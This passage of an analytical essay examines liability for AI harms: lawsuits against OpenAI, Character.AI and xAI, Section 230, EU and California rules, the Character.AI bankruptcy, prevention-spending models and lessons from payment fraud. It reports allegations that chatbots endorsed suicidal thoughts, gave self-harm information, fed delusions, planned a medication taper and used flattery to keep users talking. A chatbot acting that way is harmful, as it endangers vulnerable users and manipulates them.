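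In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Many US states apply strict liability to defective products, and *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a slide presentation on the ruling, also raises the possibility of punitive damages. The parties then settled on undisclosed terms, so other firms can't learn from the case what such a claim costs. No jury decided whether the app caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

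*Raine v. OpenAI* may come closer to producing a public dollar figure. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* reports that they want unspecified damages and a court order requiring safeguards such as age verification for all users.

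Two of the allegations would matter a good deal under Hand's test. The Raines say OpenAI's moderation systems flagged Adam's chats for self-harm but did not intervene. They also say OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. A firm that has already built a safeguard for another purpose will struggle to argue that the burden of using it was too high.

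OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Causation is probably the hardest point for any family to prove in such a case, because a detection system can establish that a user was in danger but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

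In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge can handle their common questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm methods. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion that led to the order. The motion covered eight of the cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Coordination makes each claim cheaper to bring because the lawyers can share evidence and experts, and it spares OpenAI from answering the same questions separately in each case.

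On October 14, 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco, which they expect to become part of the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). As of early December 2026, *Raine* appears not to have reached a verdict or settlement.

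Other suits involve harms besides suicide. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own in federal court, both blaming ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. In April 2026, OpenAI tried to stop the federal case on the ground that the state case came first, but failed, according to the docket for Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Adams's estate is suing over harm from someone else's conversations, so its claim tests whether a deployer has to pay for an external cost.

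### The suits over Grok's images

Most of the people suing over Grok's sexualized images are not Grok users. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh and two state attorneys general sued in November 2026, so the courts have had almost no time to respond. An older class action, by people who say others turned their photographs into abuse images, has added plaintiffs. None of these cases has yet shown how much a court would make xAI pay for an image.

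Regulators moved faster. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. A regulator can act on behalf of victims who never find their pictures, so the chance that the regulator will notice, investigate and win replaces the chance of a claim in the formula.

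| Case | Complaint | Position in early December 2026 | Known sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Wrong advice on a fare | Decided in 2024 | C$812.02 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old | Settled | Undisclosed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and coordinated cases | Deaths and psychological harm | Pending | None |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Murder and suicide | Allowed to proceed in April 2026 | None |
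| Eight states v. OpenAI | False claims of safety, children's data | Filed in October 2026 | None |
| *Al-Khatahtbeh* and two states v. Musk's companies | Sexualized images made with Grok | Filed in November 2026 | None |

### Is a chatbot's answer somebody else's speech?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, could end some of these cases before a jury hears them. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that another party provides. This is why a person defamed on a social network normally has to sue the author of the post, not the network. Claims covered by the law have almost no chance of success, so the service bears almost none of the cost of the harm.

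Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content, so the dispute is over whether an AI company helps create its chatbot's answers. It seems to, because the model composes new sentences. At the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond selecting other people's content and would fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the question. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it should not cover generative AI.

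Defenders of immunity answer that a model works from text other people wrote and responds to users' requests. They can also rely on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a website keeps its protection when it only offers a neutral tool, but loses it when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. If a user asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the unlawful idea is the user's, but Grok makes the picture, and Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok also posted the results itself. Her side seems to have the stronger argument under the law's wording. A company that only hosts an image made elsewhere has a much stronger claim to immunity.

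Plaintiffs have drafted their suits with this in mind, attacking the product's design, such as missing age checks or a system that flags danger but does nothing, rather than the words of any one answer. In *Garcia*, the company's main defense was free speech, not Section 230.

### The EU directive and the companion-chatbot laws

In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems accessed over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A company that sells an app under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if someone else built the model, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. Neither company can avoid liability through a disclaimer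 in its terms of service.

The directive also makes claims more likely to succeed. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Both provisions address the problem with Hand's test, which is that the firm holds the evidence. An older app can also come under the new rules, because substantially modifying it through an update counts as placing it on the market again.

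The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. An invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss does not qualify on its own. A woman whose picture somebody sexualized with an AI tool would need a medical diagnosis to claim, and Jake Moffatt would have recovered nothing. Such people still have to use other laws.

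California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, sets duties for operators of "companion chatbots", systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. It does not apply to ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

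Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The minimum makes it worthwhile to sue even when the harm is hard to value in dollars. If a firm omitted a required notice for 100,000 minors, and each could show a resulting injury, the minimum would total $100 million. A second California law, AB 316, stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which would rule out Air Canada's defense. New York's attorney general enforces that state's AI companion law and can seek up to $15,000 a day.

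The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of the victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The act gives platforms a reason to answer complaints quickly, but little reason to stop their own image tools from making such images. Victims who don't know an image exists also can't request its removal.

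### States as plaintiffs

State attorneys general can sue AI companies under existing law. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases, four months after Florida sued over similar concerns. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking.

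A state can generally win a consumer-protection case by proving that the company's statements misled consumers, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, as a family suing over that death must do. Penalties often apply to each violation, so the total can be large even if no single injury is.

The drawback is that the penalty is for what the firm said about the product. OpenAI could reduce its future liability by making ChatGPT safer or by promising parents less. Promising less is cheaper, but it doesn't help a teenager in crisis. The states' case would do more to make ChatGPT safer if it ended in an order requiring specific changes to the product.

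In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures in a settlement over Facebook and Instagram, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. Novak Jones (2026) puts the amount at $16.68 billion in *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*. The deal came during a federal trial of claims by 29 states. Either sum is more than 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, and the larger one exceeds Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The deal is a precedent for the size of a state settlement but not for the law on chatbots, because social networks mostly show people what other users have posted.

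### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm less when the damages could exceed its assets, a problem Shavell (1986) analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets could spend $700,000 on a safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of a $100 million harm. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $1 million of expected harm. But the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss without the safeguard is only $500,000. It will therefore go without the safeguard, even if every victim is certain to sue and win.

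Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company keep operating while a court deals with its debts, and Character Technologies put its assets up for auction. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the app, Character Technologies announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a license to some of Character's technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash.

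The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Normally in such a sale, the buyer gets the app without the debts, and people with old claims have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid before injured users. If $10 million were left for $100 million of claims, each claimant would get ten cents on the dollar.

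The company was also losing $8–9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose over $20 million between the filing and December 31, when the sale is planned to close. That is about two-fifths of what the two bids are worth. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

Character.AI told the court that high costs, together with possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators, had left it short of cash. The company says the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy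 shows that high inference costs can use up the money that would have compensated people who were injured.

Garcia also had richer defendants to pursue. Shortly before she sued, Google had made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI that brought the founders back to Google, along with dozens of staff. The deal was worth about fifty times the two bids combined. Victims of a small deployer without such a partner can recover money only from the deployer, unless they can also claim against the model provider or an insurer.

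States can still influence an insolvent company through the terms of its sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by Character.AI's privacy promises, particularly for minors, The News International reports. The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it was clear how the company had built its models and whether it had a right to the data. Such conditions could protect future users, but they might also lower the sale price and leave less money for people already hurt.

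*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out when a government should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. Liability works well when firms know more about the risks than a regulator does, and it saves administrative costs because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when firms can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to escape a suit. AI deployers know their products far better than any official does, which favors liability, but some are close to insolvency and many of their victims will never sue, which favors regulation. Shavell concluded that combining the two often works best, and SB 243 does so by imposing fixed duties and allowing private claims.

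### Do lawsuits make firms careful?

Liability has clear advantages in principle. It lets the firm, which knows most about the product, choose the safeguards, and it makes the firm pay more for worse harm. Lawsuits also uncover internal documents that no transparency report would contain. Companies respond to legal risk, too. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve the day the Raines sued it, though it is unclear how much of that work was already under way.

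Companies may also respond to legal risk by withdrawing from a market rather than making a safer product. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reports that after mass lawsuits in the early 1990s, large chemical companies stopped supplying materials for permanent medical implants, and patents for new implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. A model provider could likewise refuse to serve companion apps or medical services, which would prevent some injuries but also take away help that some people had been getting.

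Critics of liability often object first that it is slow. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, no jury has heard their case. A firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $10 million payment due in four years as a $6.8 million cost today, and the executives who made the decision may have left by then. The founders of Character.AI, for example, returned to Google weeks before the first major suit against their company.

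Courts can act much faster on a request to stop a harm than on a claim for compensation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT again to plan threats and violence. Within a week the judge had ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account the day before she sued. Such orders help only people who know they are in danger, and they don't require the firm to look for similar users. But a firm starts paying legal fees as soon as it is sued, years before any verdict.

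Another complaint is that the law is uncertain. No appeals court has said how good a suicide safeguard must be, whether a chatbot is a product in every state, or how far Section 230 reaches. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that a vague standard can make firms either too careful or not careful enough. A firm may refuse every conversation about sadness if it could lose even after behaving well, or do nothing if it could win after behaving badly. Detailed statutes reduce the problem, since an operator can check whether it sends a reminder every three hours. But more precise duties are also easier to meet without making anyone safer, since an operator can send every reminder and still have a chatbot that encourages delusions.

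Finally, even damages that are small relative to a company's revenue can justify safeguards. If each death cost a firm $10 million, 17 deaths a quarter would come to 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But a profit-seeking firm should compare the damages it could avoid with the cost of avoiding them, and some safeguards are very cheap. At the prices used earlier, screening a billion conversations with a small model costs about $128,000, and human review of the 0.05% it flags costs another $1.25 million. The screening is worth its cost if it has a better than 14% chance of preventing a single $10 million payment, leaving aside any customers it drives away.

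That reply holds only if the payment is real. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for many widely sold products, lawsuits add little to the pressure from regulators and from customers who avoid dangerous brands, while legal expenses are about as large as the compensation victims receive. The argument is weakest for the people shown in Grok's images, because they can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy its product.

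## How much prevention pays, and what payment fraud shows

Even a firm that had to pay for all the harm its product caused would let some of it happen. The first dollars spent on prevention stop the abuse that is easiest to stop, such as a program that opens accounts with throwaway email addresses. Later dollars go toward stopping abusers who are rarer or better at hiding, so each dollar prevents less harm. A profit-seeking firm stops spending when the next dollar would save it less than a dollar, and it tolerates the abuse that remains.

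### A ceiling on sensible spending

Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) applied this rule to companies protecting their data. A company starts with an expected loss, which is the chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage it would do. Each additional dollar spent on security lowers that chance by less than the one before. The company does best when one more dollar of security would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

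How much a company should spend on prevention depends on how quickly the returns fall. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad classes of function that relate spending to the chance of a break-in. In one, the chance is divided by a number that grows steadily with spending, and in the other it shrinks exponentially. For both, the best amount to spend is never more than the expected loss divided by *e* (about 2.718), or roughly 37% of it, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model. A company that expects to lose $1 million a year to break-ins should therefore spend at most about $370,000 a year preventing them, and often much less.

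The ceiling assumes that a firm can buy safety in small steps. In the earlier example of a firm with too few assets, the $700,000 safeguard removed $1 million of expected harm, so it was worth buying even though it cost 70% of the loss. An age check may be similar, because a partial one might stop nobody.

Gordon and Loeb also warn against automatically spending the most on whatever is easiest to attack, since it may be too expensive to protect. Spending on something moderately exposed may do more good.

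### Spending when the firm bears only part of the harm

Suppose that misuse of a product would do $100,000 of harm a year without any prevention, and that spending *z* dollars a year on prevention divides the harm by 1 + *z*/10,000. The first $10,000 prevents $50,000 of harm, the second prevents about $16,700, and the third prevents about $8,300, which is less than it costs. A firm that bears all the harm will therefore stop spending between $20,000 and $30,000.

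If the firm bears a share *s* of the harm, its total cost is

*z + s × 100,000 / (1 + z/10,000)*

This is lowest when

*z = √(s × 100,000 × 10,000) − 10,000*

and if the result is zero or less, the firm spends nothing.

| Share borne | Spending on prevention | Harm left | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21,600 | $31,600 | $53,200 |
| 50% | $12,400 | $44,700 | $57,100 |
| 10% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

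A firm can have a fairly good incentive to prevent harm even if it bears only part of the cost. Cutting the firm's share of the harm from 100% to 50% adds $3,900 to the combined cost of prevention and harm, while cutting it from 50% to 10% adds almost $43,000. At 10%, the first dollar spent on prevention avoids $10 of harm but saves the firm only $1, so the firm has no reason to spend it.

If a firm bears a very low share of the harm, raising that share slightly may therefore achieve nothing. In the lawsuit example, five times as many claims raised the firm's share from 1% to 5%, and defense costs brought its total to 9% of the harm. Here, a firm bearing even 9% would still spend nothing on prevention.

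Cheaper safeguards can make up for a firm bearing only a small share of the harm. If every $1,000 did what $10,000 does in the example, a firm that bore 10% of the harm would spend about $2,200 and leave $31,600 of harm, the same amount that the fully liable firm leaves with the expensive safeguard. Anthropic's probe, which cut the computing cost of its weapons filter by a large fraction, could therefore do as much for safety as a large increase in liability. The numbers in the example are invented, though, and a real firm would have trouble estimating how much its spending reduces harm, because it rarely knows how much harm it has failed to detect.

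*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses one of Gordon and Loeb's functions to model an AI market. A provider sells several competing deployers access to its AI, and both sides can pay for extra safety training. Only the deployers lose money when the AI insults a customer or gives bad advice. Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents lowers a deployer's costs and helps it take business from rivals. The provider may spend too little because its fees don't capture all the benefit of a safer AI.

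In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises safety spending, but a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model includes only accidents that make a deployer lose customers or face penalties. Harm to a stranger who never complains doesn't affect the deployer's decision, so a firm could spend more on safety than its industry would like and still spend too little once that harm is counted.

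### When to turn a customer away

Prevention can also cost a firm good customers. Suppose a detection system puts the probability that a new sign-up is an abuser at *p*. A good customer is worth *v* to the firm, and an abuser costs it *l*. Blocking the sign-up saves *p × l* on average and gives up *(1 − p) × v*, so it pays when

*p > v / (v + l)*

If a good customer is worth $20 and an abuser costs $8, as in the trials Stripe blocked, a firm should block a sign-up only when the chance of abuse is above 20/28, or 71%. For example, if ten sign-ups each have a 70% chance of abuse, on average seven abusers would cost the firm $56 and three good customers would bring in $60, so it should let all ten in.

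Almost three in ten of the people the firm blocks right at the threshold are legitimate. On its sales page *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage*, Stripe promises to block more bad actors "without turning away legitimate customers". A firm that never turned away a legitimate customer would probably admit too many abusers. Stripe's 95% precision is compatible with a 71% threshold, because most blocked sign-ups may be far more suspicious than the borderline ones.

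The threshold for blocking a user drops quickly when an abuser can do more damage. If each abuser could use $1,000 of computing, the firm should block anyone with more than a 2% chance of being an abuser, or at least ask for more proof of identity first.

Harm to other people lowers the firm's threshold only to the extent that the firm pays for it. Suppose each abuser also does $500 of harm to strangers, and the firm bears 5% of that. Its loss per abuser rises from $8 to $33, and its threshold falls to 38%. If it bore all the harm, its loss would be $508 and its threshold would be 4%. With the 38% threshold, the firm would admit a sign-up with a 20% chance of abuse, gaining an average of $16 from the chance of a good customer while exposing strangers to an average of $100 of harm. The right threshold for society is somewhat above 4%, because legitimate customers usually value a product at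 more than the firm earns from them, but it is probably far below 38%.

### Disputed cash withdrawals in Britain and America

Payment fraud offers a test of these ideas because regulators and card companies have changed who pays for it several times. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson described how banks in the US and Britain treated customers who complained that a cash machine had charged them for money they never took. US rules required the bank to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

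False claims by customers under the American rule cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, according to an estimate Anderson cites. American banks also spent less on security than British banks and suffered less fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls being puzzled by this, because American banks bore more of the losses and should have had more reason to spend.

The economist Hal Varian suggested that the explanation was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays. British banks could dismiss complaints, so they became careless about the causes. Bank employees who stole from customers knew they were unlikely to get caught. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect about two such thefts every working day. Most of the resulting withdrawals took place near the victim's home or workplace,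 and the banks treated this as evidence that the customer had been negligent.

British banks also kept no central record of complaints, so they couldn't properly monitor patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that estimate rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, or 44 times the original. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about one in four people who used a cash machine weekly would run into an error over 50 years.

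Anderson was advising the customers in that lawsuit, and his paper does not give comparable fraud rates for the two countries, so the evidence is weaker than a before-and-after measurement. It still suggests that a firm can spend heavily on security and have poor security, and that liability gives a firm a reason to find out where its losses come from. The worked example omits this incentive because it assumes that the firm already knows.

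### The US switch to chip cards

On October 1, 2015, American card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed their own rules to shift some fraud losses from banks to shops. A chip makes a card very hard to copy because it creates a new code for each payment, but it helps only if the shop has a terminal that can read it. The bank that issued the card had normally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. Under the new rules, the shop paid if it was holding up the safer system, meaning that the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no chip terminal. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid.

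Shops bought the terminals. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, the share of in-person payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

In the first year, card fraud fell in shops but rose online. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, or from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 spent. Remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The fraud rate for all card payments barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100.

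These figures could reflect growth in online shopping as well as thieves moving online, since more online payments mean more online fraud even if thieves don't change their habits. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) therefore measures fraud as a share of remote debit-card payments. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rate rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the new rule could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

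Remote fraud surged in many other countries right after they adopted chips. Hayashi offers two reasons why the United States may have avoided this. American firms already had fairly good defenses against online fraud by 2015, and thieves had less reason to switch to remote fraud because fraud in shops was still easy. The longer record for debit cards supports the second reason.

| In-person debit-card fraud, cents per $100 | 2015 | 2021 |
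|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | 1.1 | about 1.6 |

The figures come from the Kansas City Fed. The signature networks are Visa, Mastercard and Discover, which traditionally asked for a signature but stopped requiring one in 2018. Their counterfeit rate fell to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose again. One likely reason is that thieves used devices hidden in fuel pumps and cash machines to copy card data, then made cards with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may use the old magnetic stripe instead.

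A PIN would have made a lost or stolen card much harder to use. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015, fraud took 4.0 cents per $100 of in-person payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, and 12.8 cents per $100 of in-person payments made without one. The new rule pushed shops to install terminals but did not require PINs. In France and Australia, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was around 0.1 cents.

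Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that shops bore a significantly higher share of the losses after the shift, but expected the spike to shrink as more shops adopted chips. On the signature networks in 2021, shops lost 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud, the issuing banks 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents.

Cardholders' losses had jumped even though their protections under the law and the networks' rules had not changed. The Kansas City Fed suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud, but the cause is unknown. If banks did become stricter, they shifted some of the cost of fraud to cardholders, who have the least say in how the system works.

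### Britain's refunds for bank-transfer scams

In an authorized push payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, for example to buy goods that don't exist. Many British banks had joined a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, while other firms refunded 17%. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost equally. Before then, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had given the scammer an account.

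Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with the last nine months of 2023. Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Scammers got £116 of every £1 million that people sent, down from £181. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and instead looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most, and some didn't cut them at all. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since a firm that has an unusually bad year will often do better the next year.

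Interviews with the firms give firmer evidence that the rule mattered. One company outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the new liability led to a review run by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment". It began holding risky payments and watching incoming transfers more closely, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that already gave refunds more often described speeding up existing plans. This fits the worked example, in which raising a firm's share from small to large changes its spending far more than making a large share slightly larger.

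Customer cheating again appears to have been minor. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they had confirmed that the customer was lying, though a few firms suspected more lying than they could prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it is unlikely to have made most people careless.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, puts losses from these scams at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%, as reported in Seers (2026), *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. The 2025 figure may therefore include payments made before the rule.

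The delay matters most for investment scams, which victims may take an average of 18 months to report. Losses from these scams rose 40% to £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). That implies they account for about £63 million of the £92 million increase. The rest may include payments abroad, which Frontier's main figure leaves out. The trade body's comparison also starts from 2024, when many firms had already begun to prepare for the rule. Frontier's result is probably right for scams that come to light quickly, but it can't show what happened to those that take longer.

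The rule does not cover payments abroad. Losses from scams that use them were stable for several years, then grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of this £39 million increase, the increase offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also excludes, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and Frontier's main figure already includes many of them. The Payment Systems Regulator puts refunds at 97% for claims within the rule, compared with 65% for all claims, so firms have much more to gain from stopping the scams the rule covers.

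Prevention and paperwork cost the payment firms an extra £44–56 million a year, leaving a net gain of £17–29 million. Adding a likely £18 million fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and attributing all the growth in scams abroad to the rule, gives a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still expects the true figure to be positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

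These totals exclude the cost to honest customers whose payments a bank delays or questions. The regulator had forecast that cost at £6–25 million a year, enough to offset much or even all of the £17–29 million. It is similar to the cost of turning away a good sign-up, and it is easy to overlook because it isn't counted as fraud.

The rule also leaves out the online platforms where many scammers find their victims. About 69% of cases, and 30% of losses, start on these platforms, which pay none of the refunds. Banks can stop a payment but can't take down the advertisement that led to it. Seers reports that the latest figures led to renewed calls for the government to act against platforms such as Meta.

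### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Theft of model keys is the AI loss that most resembles payment fraud. The loss is a sum of money, and the provider has a record of the requests and can cancel the charges. The three developers in Mexico who got an $82,000 bill from Google were in much the same position as a British bank customer in 1992, because the company that ran the system held them responsible for its misuse.

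A rule like the American one for cash machines would make the provider refund such charges unless it could prove that the customer was cheating. This would give the provider a strong reason to offer spending caps that work. Some customers would run up bills and blame a thief, which could cost more than it did at cash machines because nobody could withdraw $82,000 from those in two days.

A card network can charge a loss back without going to court because the payment leaves a record of the amount, the shop and the bank. Injuries are much harder to handle this way. When someone uses an AI tool to sexualize a woman's photograph, no record puts an amount on the harm to her, and a chat log can't establish whether a chatbot caused a death.

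Contracts also already connect everyone who might pay for a counterfeit card, so the card networks could shift the loss by changing their rules. The woman in the photograph has no contract with the deployer. A refund also repairs most of the damage from a copied card, but money is a weaker remedy for other harms. In a survey, 85% of people who had fallen for bank-transfer scams reported long-term effects, and no payment can reverse a death.

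Even in banking, a rule's effect is hardest to measure when losses take a long time to emerge. Investment scams made up 38% of British bank-transfer scam losses in 2025, and Frontier Economics could not tell from a full year of data whether the refund rule had reduced them. Injury lawsuits are also slow, so the effects of a new liability rule for chatbots could take years to measure.

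## How contracts and insurance divide the risk between provider and deployer

A deployer can try to pass the cost of misuse to the model provider through its contract, or to an insurer by buying a policy. But providers' standard contracts cover little besides copyright suits and similar claims, and some insurers have started to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies.

### What the providers promise

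An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from a lawsuit. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a paying customer against a claim that the customer's use of Claude, or Claude's answers, infringed someone's intellectual property, and will pay any judgment. The indemnity also covers claims about Anthropic's training data, but not injuries, bad advice or a customer's financial loss.

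OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, include a similar promise. A customer loses this protection by disabling, ignoring or not using OpenAI's relevant filters or safety features, which gives a shop a reason to leave them on. But the promise covers only intellectual property claims, so a shop that switched off a self-harm filter would not lose any protection against injury claims.

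Google Cloud announced two indemnities in 2023, one for its training data and one for what its models produce. They apply to listed Google Cloud services, including the Gemini models. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, a collection of contract clauses, gives wording that requires the customer to be paying for the service and not using a free tier or credits. A startup using Google's free credit would therefore have no such cover.

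It makes sense for the provider to take on the intellectual property risk, because the provider chose the training data and a shop that deploys the model can't check billions of documents for copyright problems. The same argument applies to weapons advice, but the standard terms leave the shop without cover if the provider's screening for it fails.

### What stays with the shop

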